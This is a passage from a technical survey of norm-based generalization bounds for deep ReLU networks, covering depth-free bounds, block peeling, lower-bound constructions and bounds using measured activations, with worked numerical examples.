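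Gonon and colleagues reduced the path norm of the 18-layer network to about $10^{17}$ by removing small weights over 19 rounds of pruning. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate than the original, so much of the path norm was unnecessary for accuracy. But even the smallest value was still about 16 orders of magnitude too large. One reason is that the bound allows for an input that activates every path at once, while a real input activates only some of them.

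Gonon and colleagues also computed the $L^2$ path norm, the square root of the sum of the squared path products. It was only 250 for the 18-layer network, and they suggest looking for bounds that use it. Such a bound would have to include the width, because the $L^2$ path norm corresponds to the group norm with $p=2$ and $q=\infty$, for which $1/p+1/q$ is only 0.5. In the numerical example with weights of $\pm0.02$, each output has $10^{20}$ paths leading to it, an $L^1$ path norm of 1,024 and an $L^2$ path norm of about $10^{-7}$. A small $L^2$ path norm may therefore mean only that the network has very many paths.

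## How norm constraints remove the dependence on depth

Peeling inside an exponential leaves a factor of $\sqrt d$ in the bound, which is too large for some networks. One example is the earlier chain, whose first layer is a weight vector and whose later layers are single numbers. At any depth, this chain is as easy to learn as a linear predictor with the same product of norms, but at 10,000 layers the $\sqrt d$ theorem gives it a bound 119 times as large as the linear predictor's. Golowich and colleagues argue that a satisfactory analysis should give the right answer for this chain, and they found a second argument that does.

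The chain is easy to learn because only one number passes from each layer to the next. They show that something similar happens in any very deep network whose norms are suitably limited. To see why, suppose that all activations are the identity, every matrix before the last layer is diagonal, and every layer has Frobenius norm at most 1. The network then multiplies each input coordinate by the product of that coordinate's weights. If every layer divides its norm equally between two coordinates, each weight is $1/\sqrt2$, and after 100 layers the product is $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$. The output can stay away from zero only if most layers put nearly all their norm on the same coordinate, which makes those layers close to rank-one matrices.

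### Finding a layer close to rank one

For general networks, fix a finite $p\ge1$. Suppose that the product of the layers' Schatten $p$-norms is at most $M$ and the product of their spectral norms is at least $\Gamma$. A Schatten norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and the two are equal only if the matrix has a single non-zero singular value. The ratio $\|W_j\|_p/\|W_j\|$ therefore measures how far layer $j$ is from rank one. Taking logarithms of the two products gives

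$$\sum_{j=1}^d\ln\frac{\|W_j\|_p}{\|W_j\|}\le\ln\frac M\Gamma.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the first $r$ terms also add up to at most $\ln(M/\Gamma)$. The smallest of them is at most their average, which is at most $\ln(M/\Gamma)/r$, so at least one of the first $r$ layers has a ratio of at most $(M/\Gamma)^{1/r}$. If $M/\Gamma=1{,}024$, this bound is 2 for $r=10$, 1.07 for $r=100$ and 1.007 for $r=1{,}000$.

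Now replace that layer by its leading singular part. If its singular values are $s_1\ge s_2\ge\cdots$, the leading part is $s_1uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are the singular vectors of length 1 that belong to $s_1$. The discarded part has spectral norm $s_2$, and

$$\Big(\frac{s_2}{s_1}\Big)^p\le\frac{\sum_{k\ge2}s_k^p}{s_1^p}=\Big(\frac{\|W\|_p}{\|W\|}\Big)^p-1\le e^{p\ln(M/\Gamma)/r}-1.$$

For $r\ge p\ln(M/\Gamma)$ the exponent is at most 1, and the right-hand side is then at most twice the exponent. The earlier argument for changing one layer at a time turns this into a limit on the output. On any input of length at most $B$, the replacement changes the output by at most

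$$B\Big(\prod_{j=1}^d\|W_j\|\Big)\Big(\frac{2p\ln(M/\Gamma)}r\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For smaller $r$, this expression exceeds $B\prod_j\|W_j\|$, the largest output the network can produce. The claim then holds trivially, because we can replace the layer with the zero matrix.

With $p=2$ and $M/\Gamma=1{,}024$, the error bound falls below the largest possible output only for $r\ge28$, and reducing it to a tenth of that output takes about 2,800 layers. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for the numerical example, which has ten layers of Frobenius norm 2. Each matrix in that example may have four singular values of 1, and discarding three of them changes the layer greatly.

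The theorem requires a lower limit $\Gamma$ on the product of the spectral norms, and Golowich and colleagues relate $\Gamma$ to the margin. With two classes, no margin can exceed $B\prod_j\|W_j\|$, so the margin bound holds trivially for any network whose product is below $\gamma/B$, as in the PAC-Bayes proof.

The restriction to finite $p$ is essential. For $p=\infty$ the Schatten norm is the spectral norm, so every ratio is 1 regardless of rank. If every weight matrix is the identity, the product of the spectral norms is 1 at any depth, but no layer is close to rank one.

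### A function of one variable

Suppose layer $k$ has been replaced by $s_1uv^\top$. The later layers then depend on the layer's input $z$ only through the number $v^\top z$, so the full network is a depth-$k$ network with one output, followed by a function of one variable. That function's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms, and composing it with the ramp loss multiplies this constant by at most a factor of order $1/\gamma$.

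The contraction inequality deals with a single fixed function, but here the function of one variable depends on the weights of the later layers. Golowich and colleagues therefore proved a bound that allows every such function at once. Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of functions with values between $-A$ and $A$, and compose its members with all functions of one variable that have Lipschitz constant at most $\rho$ and a fixed value at zero. The resulting class has complexity at most

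$$c\,\rho\Big(\frac A{\sqrt m}+\ln^{3/2}(m)\,\mathcal R(\mathcal H)\Big),$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. For $m=50{,}000$, the factor $\ln^{3/2}(m)$ is about 36.

The proof combines a cover of the outer functions with a cover of $\mathcal H$, so the logarithms of the two covering numbers add. Sudakov's inequality bounds the covering number of $\mathcal H$ in terms of its complexity. For the outer functions, the logarithm is of order $\rho A/\varepsilon$, by the earlier count for Lipschitz functions with $n=1$. This gives a term proportional to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ in Dudley's integral, which stays finite down to zero, so the outer functions contribute only about $\rho A/\sqrt m$. With more than two variables, the corresponding integral diverges.

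For a ReLU network without offsets, this theorem is more generous than necessary. The later layers are positively homogeneous, so the function of one variable that they compute is a straight line on each side of zero:

$$t\mapsto a\max\{0,t\}+b\max\{0,-t\}.$$

If the network has a single output, the contraction inequality applies to all functions of this form and adds only a constant factor, not a power of $\ln m$. It also follows that if the first layer has rank one, the whole network is a linear predictor with one slope for positive values and another for negative ones.

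Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, apply the composition theorem to neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's representations of each class gather around the class mean, and the rank of the top weight matrices falls to one less than the number of classes. With two classes, the rank is one. All the layers above the first collapsed one then drop out of the bound, which reduces the network's effective depth.

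The improvement is smaller with more classes. Golowich and colleagues note, without developing the idea, that when a layer is close to rank $k$, the layers after it can be treated as a Lipschitz function of $k$ variables. For ten classes, $k=9$, and the covering argument for such functions gives a rate of $m^{-1/9}$, which is 0.30 for $m = 50{,}000$ examples.

### Balancing the two errors

The layer close to rank one can be in a different position in each network, so the proof uses the union of $r$ classes, one for each position, which adds a term of order $\sqrt{\ln r/m}$. (Golowich and colleagues credit Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky with noticing that the proof needs this step.) The choice of $r$ is a tradeoff, since a small $r$ keeps the first part of the network shallow but a large $r$ guarantees a layer closer to rank one.

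With Frobenius norms, $p=2$ and $M=\prod_jM_j$. The $\sqrt d$ theorem limits the complexity of the shallow part to order $\sqrt{r/m}$, and the replacement error is of order $\sqrt{\ln(M/\Gamma)/r}$. Both have the same factor $BM/\gamma$ in front. Ignoring logarithms of $m$, they are equal when $r=\sqrt{m\ln(M/\Gamma)}$, which is about 590 for 50,000 examples and $M/\Gamma=1{,}024$. The theorem states that

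$$\mathcal R(\mathcal F_\gamma)\le O\left(\frac{BM}\gamma\,\min\left\{\frac{\ln^{3/4}(m)\sqrt{\ln(M/\Gamma)}}{m^{1/4}},\;\sqrt{\frac dm}\right\}\right),$$

where $\ln(M/\Gamma)$ counts as 1 if it is smaller than 1. The first entry contains neither the depth nor the width. If the norms stay within fixed limits, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is the same for a network of any size. Golowich and colleagues believe this was the first such result for standard networks that assumes only limits on norms.

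The price is a slower rate. Halving the depth-free entry takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times for the other entry. Ignoring the power of $\ln m$, the depth-free entry is the smaller one only if

$$d>\sqrt m\,\ln\frac M\Gamma,$$

which is about 1,550 layers for $M/\Gamma=1{,}024$ and 50,000 examples. Including the power of $\ln m$ raises this to about 55,000 layers. (The stated theorem is slightly weaker than its proof. Balancing the two errors gives the fourth root of $\ln(M/\Gamma)$ instead of the square root, which would lower the 1,550 to 590.)

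These figures assume that $M/\Gamma$ stays at 1,024 as the network gets deeper. If every additional layer also has Frobenius norm 2 and spectral norm 1, then $\ln(M/\Gamma)=0.69d$. The right-hand side of the condition is then about $155d$, so no depth satisfies the condition.

The same balance gives a rate of $m^{-1/(p+2)}$ for the Schatten $p$-norm in general. For $p=1$, where the norm is the sum of the singular values, the rate is $m^{-1/3}$. The rate slows as $p$ grows because a larger $p$ constrains the small singular values less.

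The method can also start from a different bound for the shallow part. Suppose $\|W_j\|\le S_j$ and $\|W_j^\top\|_{2,1}\le K\|W_j\|$ for every layer. The covering bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky then grows like $d^{3/2}$, and the reduction turns it into

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{BK\prod_jS_j}\gamma\,\min\left\{\frac{\ln^{3/8}(M/\Gamma)}{m^{1/8}},\;\sqrt{\frac{d^3}m}\right\}\right),$$

where $M$ is again the product of the limits on the Frobenius norms. Here that product appears only inside a logarithm, and the product outside is one of spectral norms. The depth-free entry also takes over much earlier, at about 24 layers for $M/\Gamma=1{,}024$ and 50,000 examples. But its rate is very slow, since halving it takes 256 times as many examples. At these values it is about 0.54, so even with $B=\gamma=1$ and spectral norms of 1, the rough size of the bound is below 1 only if $K$ is less than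 about 1.9. In the numerical example $K=20$. Because the PAC-Bayes bound is never smaller than the covering bound, apart from constants and logarithms, this result also provides a depth-free version of it.

### Peeling in blocks

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, found a way to remove the factor $\sqrt d$ for many networks without slowing the rate in $m$. The method uses limits on both norms of each layer, $\|W_j\|_F\le M_j$ and $\|W_j\|\le S_j$. Let

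$$R(k)=\prod_{j=1}^k\frac{S_j}{M_j},\qquad R(0)=1,$$

be the ratio of the spectral product to the Frobenius product over the first $k$ layers. For ReLU networks with a single output,

$$\mathcal R\le\frac{15\,B\prod_{j=1}^dM_j}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}R(k)}.$$

No $R(k)$ exceeds 1, so the sum is at most $d$, and the bound is never worse than that of the $\sqrt d$ theorem, apart from the constant. If every layer's Frobenius norm is at least twice its spectral norm, the sum stays below 2 at any depth.

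The improvement comes from tightening a loose estimate in the $\sqrt d$ proof. That proof uses a single exponential with a parameter $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces what each peeled layer adds to the bound but increases the term for random fluctuations. The proof overestimates these fluctuations because it bounds them only after peeling every layer and factoring out all the Frobenius norms. The first $k$ layers can increase an input's length by at most the product of their spectral norms, so flipping one random sign changes the random sum of their outputs by at most $2B\prod_{j\le k}S_j$. This is smaller by the factor $R(k)$ than the estimate using the Frobenius product.

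Sellke therefore divides the layers into blocks and peels each block inside its own exponential. Above layer $k$ the fluctuations are relatively small, so $\lambda$ can be larger and each peeled layer costs less. Going from the first $k$ layers to the first $l$ layers increases the complexity, measured relative to the Frobenius product, by at most

$$\frac{5B\,R(k)\sqrt{l-k}}{\sqrt m}.$$

A single block from the inputs to the output brings back the factor $\sqrt d$. With several blocks, only the first pays the full price. In the numerical example, $R(k)=2^{-k}$. One block of ten layers gives $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, while five blocks of two layers give

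$$\sqrt2\Big(1+\frac14+\frac1{16}+\frac1{64}+\frac1{256}\Big)\approx1.88.$$

To prove the general theorem, Sellke ends a block each time $R$ halves, then sums over the blocks using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

For the example, the theorem gives a bound of 97, or 6.5 without its constant factor of 15. Using the five blocks directly gives 43. The $\sqrt d$ theorem gives 21.6, so it is still the better guarantee at ten layers. If all layers have the same norms as in the example, two-layer blocks give the smaller bound from 52 layers on. At 52 layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is $4.5\times10^{15}$.

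The bound depends on the order of the layers. For example, a network might have 100 layers of spectral norm 1, ten with Frobenius norm 2 and ninety with rank one and Frobenius norm 1. The product of the Frobenius norms is 1,024 in any order. If the ten layers come first, $R$ falls quickly, the sum is 2.1 and the rough size of the bound is 6.6. If they come last, $R$ stays at 1 for ninety layers, the sum is 92 and the rough size is 44.

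Yet the second arrangement is easier to learn. Its first layer has rank one, so the network is a linear predictor followed by a function of one variable. The composition theorem therefore applies with no replacement error and requires only the spectral norms of the later layers. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx0.0045$. Blocks thus help when the early layers are far from rank one, while rank-one replacement helps when one of them is close to it.

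*On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (Truong, 2022) gives a bound for ReLU networks that depends on depth only through a product of the largest absolute row sums. The proof is flawed because it removes each ReLU without the usual factor of 2, a step that fails in the three-input example of Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) avoids an explicit depth factor, but only for networks close to their initialization.

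### The cost of the Frobenius product

A bound can still grow with depth after $d$ is removed from the formula. Except for the depth-free covering bound and the case of networks with an exactly rank-one layer, the results above still have the product of the layers' Frobenius norms as a factor. Golowich and colleagues call it quite restrictive in practice to bound this product by a constant, and point out that it equals $2^d$ if every layer has Frobenius norm 2.

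The table shows the effect for layers of spectral norm 1, with $B=\gamma=1$ and 50,000 examples. The second column includes all constants in the $\sqrt d$ theorem, and the last two columns omit the constant 15 from the block theorem.

| Frobenius norm of each layer | $\sqrt d$ theorem, 10 layers | Block theorem, 10 layers | Block theorem, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
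| 1.01 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.097 |
| 1.1 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.44 | $3\times10^{15}$ |
| 2 (the example) | 22 | 6.5 | $8\times10^{27}$ |

The first row gives useful bounds. For two classes, the margin bound doubles the complexity of 0.021 and adds about 0.02, so the test error exceeds $\hat L_\gamma$ by at most about 6 percentage points. But the Frobenius norm in this row equals the spectral norm, so every layer has rank one and the network is little more than a linear predictor. With a Frobenius norm of 1.1, the squares of each layer's remaining singular values can add up to 0.21. The bound is then still useful for ten layers, at about 13 percentage points, but not for a hundred.

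*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* objects that the number of examples required by the $\sqrt d$ theorem grows like $r^d$ when the layers have rank $r$ and their non-zero singular values all equal 1. The objection also applies to the block theorem, where each additional layer multiplies this number by $r$.

Pinto and colleagues compare the bounds on networks of this type, up to constants and logarithms. The $\sqrt d$ theorem becomes $\sqrt{dr^d/m}$, while the covering and PAC-Bayes bounds both become $\sqrt{d^3rh/m}$. For width 100, the first expression is smaller up to 15 layers if the rank is 2, but only up to seven layers if the rank is 4. For deeper networks the spectral norms win, despite the factor $d^{3/2}$ and the dependence on width. (More recent bounds exploit low rank without any product of Frobenius norms.)

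### When training could keep the product small

The depth-free theorems would be more relevant if training kept the Frobenius product from growing as layers are added. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022), Timor, Vardi and Shamir identified a case where this happens. Suppose a ReLU network with $k$ layers, each of Frobenius norm at most $b>1$, fits a data set exactly. The targets are single non-negative numbers, and at least one input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1. The case concerns the network of any greater depth $d$, and at least the same width, that fits the data with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

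The norms of this network can be bounded by comparing it with another network of depth $d$, built by shrinking the $k$ original layers until each has Frobenius norm at most $b^{k/d}$ and then adding $d-k$ layers that each consist of the single weight $b^{k/d}$. The shrinking and the added weights cancel, so the deeper network computes the same function on the data. The network with the smallest sum of squares can't have a larger sum than this one, and its layers must all have equal Frobenius norms, because otherwise rescaling them would reduce the sum. Each norm is therefore at most $b^{k/d}$, and the product is at most $b^k$ at every depth.

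If ten layers of Frobenius norm 2 suffice to fit the data, a hundred layers need norms of at most 1.07 each, and the product of the norms stays at or below 1,024. The product of the spectral norms is at least 1, since the network must turn an input of length at most 1 into an output of at least 1. The average layer therefore approaches rank one as the depth grows, and the assumptions behind the depth-free theorem hold. The bound still contains a factor of up to 1,024, which adding layers does not remove. The size of this factor depends on how small the product of norms can be while the network still fits the data.

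Classification is less favourable because the added layers must pass on both positive and negative scores, which takes two ReLU units instead of one. For the network that achieves margin 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights, Timor and colleagues show only that the harmonic mean of the layers' Frobenius-to-spectral norm ratios is at most about $\sqrt2$ at large depth. A ratio of $\sqrt2$ in each of 100 layers would make the product of Frobenius norms $2^{50}\approx10^{15}$ times the product of spectral norms.

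Both results concern networks with the smallest possible norm, which training may not find. Timor and colleagues also studied networks with two layers of width 2, trained on two examples with the squared error and without weight decay. For almost every such data set, some network with a rank-one first layer fits the data exactly. But gradient descent with very small steps does not converge to such a network if the inputs are more than 90 degrees apart, the two target vectors point along different lines, and the initial weights are small. Of 288 training runs on one such data set, 79 fit the data, and all 79 ended with weight matrices far from rank one.

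## What no bound based only on norms can avoid

Every norm-based bound above contains a product of the layers' norms, and most also grow with depth or width. Better proofs might remove some of these factors, but others have to stay because some networks with small norms can fit arbitrary labels.

### What a lower bound rules out

A lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of a class proves that, on some inputs, networks in the class can match random signs to at least a certain degree. For a suitable data distribution, the largest generalization gap in the class then averages at least about half that complexity, up to a term of order $1/\sqrt m$. No generalization bound that holds for the whole class and every distribution can be smaller than this average gap.

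A bound that uses only norms has the same value for every network with those norms, so it has to be large enough to cover the one with the largest generalization gap. A trained network with the same norms may have a far smaller gap.

Shattering leads to a stronger conclusion. Suppose a class of networks can produce every labelling of $N$ points with some margin. A coin flip fixes each point's label in advance, and the data are then drawn at random from these points. After $N/2$ draws, a learner has still not seen about 61% of the points and can only guess their labels. Its error averages about 30% whatever algorithm it uses, although some network in the class makes no errors.

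### Labelling the corners of a cube

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro built networks that shatter all $N=2^n$ corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, the points whose coordinates are all $\pm1$. The first layer has one unit for each corner, with that corner's coordinates as its incoming weights. The weighted sum is $n$ at the unit's own corner and at most $n-2$ at any other. Subtracting $n-1$ before the ReLU leaves 1 at the unit's own corner and 0 elsewhere. A single output unit then multiplies each first-layer unit's output by its corner's label, $+1$ or $-1$.

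The Frobenius norms of the two layers are $\sqrt{N(n+(n-1)^2)}$ and $\sqrt N$, so their product is about $nN$. A class of networks whose product of Frobenius norms is at most $M$ can therefore shatter about $M/\log_2M$ points. (The paper omits the offset $n-1$ from the norm, which makes its value too small by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. This matters little because $N$ is exponential in $n$.)

Passing the output through more layers, each a single unit with weight 1, makes the network deeper. The labels then have to be 0 and 1, because a ReLU would set negative outputs to 0. The added layers don't change the product of the norms, and rescaling can give all $d$ layers the same norm. A limit $S$ on the sum of the squared weights therefore allows $M=(S/d)^{d/2}$.

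If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, a ten-layer network can shatter 128 corners, a twenty-layer network 65,536 and a thirty-layer network 33.5 million. Limiting the overall size of the weights therefore doesn't prevent the sample size from growing exponentially with depth, as long as the typical layer norm stays above 1. If $S$ is fixed while layers are added, $S/d$ eventually falls below 1 and $M$ shrinks.

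The extra capacity of deeper networks can also be useful. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) likewise limited the sum of squared weights and allowed any width. They proved that three-layer networks can learn some functions from a number of examples polynomial in the input dimension, while two-layer networks need exponentially many, whatever the limit on their norm. They also proved that any function two-layer networks can learn from polynomially many examples can be learned from polynomially many by three-layer networks.

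A variation on the cube construction shows why bounds based on some norms can't avoid depending on width. Suppose the norm is the largest Euclidean length of any unit's incoming weights. Replacing a unit with $h$ copies of itself, then adding a unit that averages them with weights $1/h$, leaves the function unchanged. The copied layer's norm also stays the same, but the averaging unit's weights have length only $1/\sqrt h$. Each further layer can reduce the product of the norms by the same factor. With ten layers of width 100, the product falls by a factor of $10^8$.

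For the general group norm with exponents $p$ and $q$, the reduction per layer is $h^{1-1/p-1/q}$. When $1/p+1/q<1$, wide enough networks with at least three layers can shatter any number of points with an arbitrarily small product of norms. The upper bound contains the same power of $h$, applied to one more layer.

### Why the product has to stay

For spectral norms, Bartlett and colleagues used the fact that a ReLU network can compute any linear function $a^\top x$. Two units in the first layer receive $a^\top x$ and $-a^\top x$, the middle layers copy both signals, and the last layer subtracts one from the other:

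$$\sigma(a^\top x)-\sigma(-a^\top x)=a^\top x.$$

The spectral norms are $\sqrt2\,\|a\|$ for the first layer, 1 for each middle layer and $\sqrt2$ for the last. Their product is $2\|a\|$ at any depth. Networks whose product of spectral norms is at most $r$ therefore include all linear predictors with $\|a\|\le r/2$, and their complexity is at least

$$\mathcal R\ge\frac{c\,r}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^m\|x_i\|^2}$$

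for a constant $c$. If all inputs have length $B$, this is $c\,rB/\sqrt m$.

The theorem in the paper lacks the factor $1/m$, which the appendix proof drops from the definition of Rademacher complexity partway through. Without this factor, the lower bound for 50,000 inputs of length 1 and $r=1$ would be about 79, which is impossible because no score in the class exceeds 1 in absolute value. With the factor, the bound is about 0.0016.

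A bound can't replace the product of the norms with the norm of the product of the matrices. If $W_1$ has rows $1$ and $-1$ and $W_2=(1\;\;1)$, then $W_2W_1=0$, but the network computes $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)=|x|$.

These lower bounds apply to the scores, or to losses that grow in proportion to them. The ramp loss never exceeds 1, so a bound that also depends on the number of weights can keep the product of norms inside a logarithm. A bound that uses neither the width nor the input dimension cannot do this. Take $N$ orthogonal inputs of length 1. A first layer with a single unit can respond to any subset of them, and later layers with one weight each can amplify the response. If the product of the Frobenius norms is $M$, the output can be $M/\sqrt N$ on the subset and 0 on the other inputs.

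In the numerical example, $M=1{,}024$, so the class can shatter 262,144 points with outputs 0 and 2, a margin of 1 on either side of a fixed threshold. A training set of 50,000 random draws contains about 17% of these points. Some network in the class classifies all of those correctly and the rest incorrectly, so any bound based only on the Frobenius norms must be at least about 0.83. The networks in this argument have spectral norm 2 in every layer, whereas the example's layers have spectral norm 1, so a bound that uses both norms could still be smaller.

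### Why spectral norms alone leave the width

Golowich and colleagues proved a lower bound for every Schatten norm. If layer $j$ has Schatten $p$-norm at most $M_p(j)$, then for some inputs and a loss with Lipschitz constant $1/\gamma$, the complexity is at least of order

$$\frac{B\prod_{j=1}^dM_p(j)}{\gamma\sqrt m}\;h^{\max\{0,\,1/2-1/p\}}.$$

For the Frobenius norm, $p=2$ and the width disappears. For the spectral norm, $p=\infty$ and a factor of $\sqrt h$ remains.

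In the construction for $p>2$, the inputs cycle through $h$ coordinate directions, each with length $B$. The first layer is a diagonal matrix that gives each direction its own weight, the activation takes the largest coordinate, and the remaining layers only rescale it. The $m/h$ examples in each direction can therefore have a positive output or zero, independently of the other directions. Their random signs typically sum to about $\sqrt{m/h}$ in absolute value, so choosing the best output for each direction gives a total of order $h\sqrt{m/h}=\sqrt{hm}$. A spectral norm limit allows every diagonal weight to be at its maximum at once, whereas a Frobenius limit allows each only $1/\sqrt h$ of that maximum, which cancels the extra factor of $\sqrt h$.

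Golowich and colleagues note that beyond depth one their construction needs an activation that combines all the units, as taking the largest coordinate does. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the construction doesn't by itself settle the question for ReLU networks. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound for two-layer ReLU networks that exceeds the one from the Lipschitz constant by a factor of up to $\sqrt h$.

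This factor arises, for example, when the first layer is a Hadamard matrix, scaled so that its entries are $\pm1/\sqrt h$ and its columns are orthogonal and have length 1. The columns for coordinate directions that should give output 0 are set to zero, which keeps the spectral norm at most 1. Any other direction produces $h$ signals of size $B/\sqrt h$, typically half positive and half negative. The ReLU removes the negative signals, which would otherwise cancel the positive ones. The output unit adds the remaining signals with weights $1/\sqrt h$, giving $B/2$.

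Such a network can shatter $h$ points although none of its layers lengthens a vector. The output is never negative, so adding layers with one unit and weight 1 extends the construction to any depth. The extra factor in the theorem of Golowich and colleagues is a power of the width, although Sellke cites the theorem as proof that spectral-norm bounds must depend on depth.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, confirmed that limiting the hidden layer's spectral norm is generally not enough for a width-free guarantee, while limiting its Frobenius norm is. They also found that spectral norm limits suffice for sufficiently smooth activations, including in deeper networks, and for certain convolutional networks. The Hadamard example suggests why smoothness helps. Its signals shrink like $1/\sqrt h$, and a smooth activation is almost linear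 on such small signals, so they nearly cancel again.

### Which gaps remain

The table compares upper and lower bounds, omitting constants and logarithms. Each bound is the entry in the second or third column times $B\prod_j\|W_j\|_*/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm in the first column, except in the third row, where it is the spectral norm. For row $\ell_1$ norms, $B$ is the largest input coordinate instead of the largest length of an input vector.

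| Limit on each layer | Upper bound | Lower bound | Rough sizes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt d$ | 1 | 14.5 and 4.6 |
| Spectral norm | $d^{3/2}h$ | $\sqrt h$ | 14 and 0.045 |
| Spectral norm, and (2,1) norm at most $K$ times as large | $d^{3/2}K$ | $\sqrt K$ | 2.8 and 0.02 |
| Largest $\ell_1$ norm of any row | $\sqrt{d+\ln n}$ | 1 | 17.5 and 4.6 |

The third row's lower bound comes from a $K\times K$ Hadamard matrix, whose (2,1) norm is $K$. The reduction to linear functions gives a lower bound of only 1. Neither lower bound contains a power of the depth, so the factor $d^{3/2}$ remains the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds for networks whose spectral norms are close to 1.

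*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) gives both bounds with constants for row $\ell_1$ norms. In the example, the bounds differ by a factor of about 15 if at least one input coordinate always has its largest possible size. Depth and input dimension account for a factor of 3.8 of this.

The $\sqrt d$ gap for Frobenius norms has narrowed since 2023, because the factor remains in Sellke's theorem only when the early layers can be close to rank one. Limiting only the Frobenius norms still allows such layers. Nakhleh and Nowak's 2026 bounds still grow like $\sqrt d$, or like $d$ for some activations.

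The depth-free bound of Golowich and colleagues avoids $\sqrt d$ but shrinks only like $m^{-1/4}$, while the lower bound shrinks like $m^{-1/2}$. The best depth-free rate when only Frobenius norms are limited lies somewhere between the two. *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that the error of ReLU networks scales like $1/\sqrt m$, so a faster rate of $1/m$ seems unattainable even for methods that don't rely on uniform convergence.

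Magen and Shamir removed both depth and width from the bound in another way. Their bound uses the Frobenius norm $F$ of the first layer and the product $\Lambda$ of the other layers' spectral norms. A first layer with small Frobenius norm has few large singular values, so the rest of the network is roughly a Lipschitz function of few variables. The sample size required for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is again exponential in $F^2\Lambda^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Halving $\varepsilon$ raises the required number of examples to about its fourth power. They proved that this exponential dependence is unavoidable for some activations, but those activations act on all units jointly, so ReLU networks may need far fewer examples.

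For networks with one hidden layer, Lei and Xie's upper and lower bounds nearly match. Unlike earlier lower bounds, theirs also covers distances from a non-zero initialization.

### Information beyond the norms

The constructions above combine unusual inputs with weights that store an arbitrary list of labels. A bound can be smaller if it uses information that excludes such cases.

Some of this information can come from the data. If the inputs lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, a first layer of spectral norm 1 acts on them like a matrix of Frobenius norm at most $\sqrt k$. For one hidden layer and a single output, the factor $\sqrt h$ then becomes $\sqrt k$.

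A bound can't remove the product of spectral norms by using information about the inputs alone, because the lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues holds for every set of inputs. Removing the product requires information about the trained weights, such as how strongly the network responds to small changes at its training examples. Bartlett and colleagues asked whether an average over the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constants of the activations, or whether better lower bounds would rule this out. There is a separate argument that uniform convergence may not explain generalization at all, even with information about the trained weights.

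## Bounds that use properties of the trained network

The product of spectral norms bounds how much a network can stretch an input by supposing that every layer stretches it as much as possible, but real inputs rarely come close to this. After training, one can measure the norms of the network's activations and how sensitive its output is to small changes at each training example. It is difficult to turn these measurements into a guarantee for new data, where the activations could be larger and the output more sensitive.

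### Measured signals in place of products

In the covering proof of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, products of spectral norms limit both the length of the signal entering each layer and the growth of errors in the layers after it. Wei and Ma use measurements instead. Let $t_{j-1}$ be the greatest length, over the training examples, of the signal that enters layer $j$. Let $\kappa_j$ be the largest spectral norm, again over the training examples, of the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to the output of layer $j$. If $b_j$ is the (2,1) distance of $W_j$ from its reference matrix, the leading term of their bound is

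$$\frac1{\gamma\sqrt m}\left(\sum_{j=1}^d\big(t_{j-1}\,b_j\,\kappa_j\big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Replacing $t_{j-1}$ with $B\prod_{i<j}\|W_i\|$ and $\kappa_j$ with $\prod_{i>j}\|W_i\|$ gives back the spectral bound.

The standard proof of a generalization bound swaps training examples with fresh ones, and it requires the class of networks to stay the same after the swap. It therefore doesn't apply directly to the class of networks whose signals and Jacobians are small on the training data, because swapping examples changes which networks belong to that class. Small Jacobians on the training data are also not enough to guarantee generalization, because a function can be perfectly flat around each of 50,000 training inputs, with the right label at each, and still be steep and wrong everywhere else.

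Wei and Ma instead build the measurements into the loss. For a threshold $\kappa$, they define a soft indicator that equals 1 for values up to $\kappa$, falls linearly to 0 at $2\kappa$, and stays at 0 beyond that. If $\ell$ is the original loss, with values between 0 and 1, the augmented loss is

$$\tilde\ell=1-(1-\ell)\prod_q I_q,$$

where each $I_q$ is the soft indicator of one measured quantity. When every quantity is below its threshold, $\tilde\ell=\ell$. When any quantity is more than twice its threshold, $\tilde\ell=1$, so the example counts as an error whatever the network predicts. A loss of 0.2 with a single indicator at one half becomes 0.6.

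The augmented loss is never smaller than the original. For fixed thresholds, it defines a class that does not depend on the data, so the usual theorems apply. If the thresholds are the largest values on the training set, the two losses are equal on that set. The average augmented loss on new data, and therefore the true error, then exceeds the ordinary training loss by at most the complexity term. With a union bound over a grid of thresholds, one can choose them after training.

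### Making the loss Lipschitz at every layer

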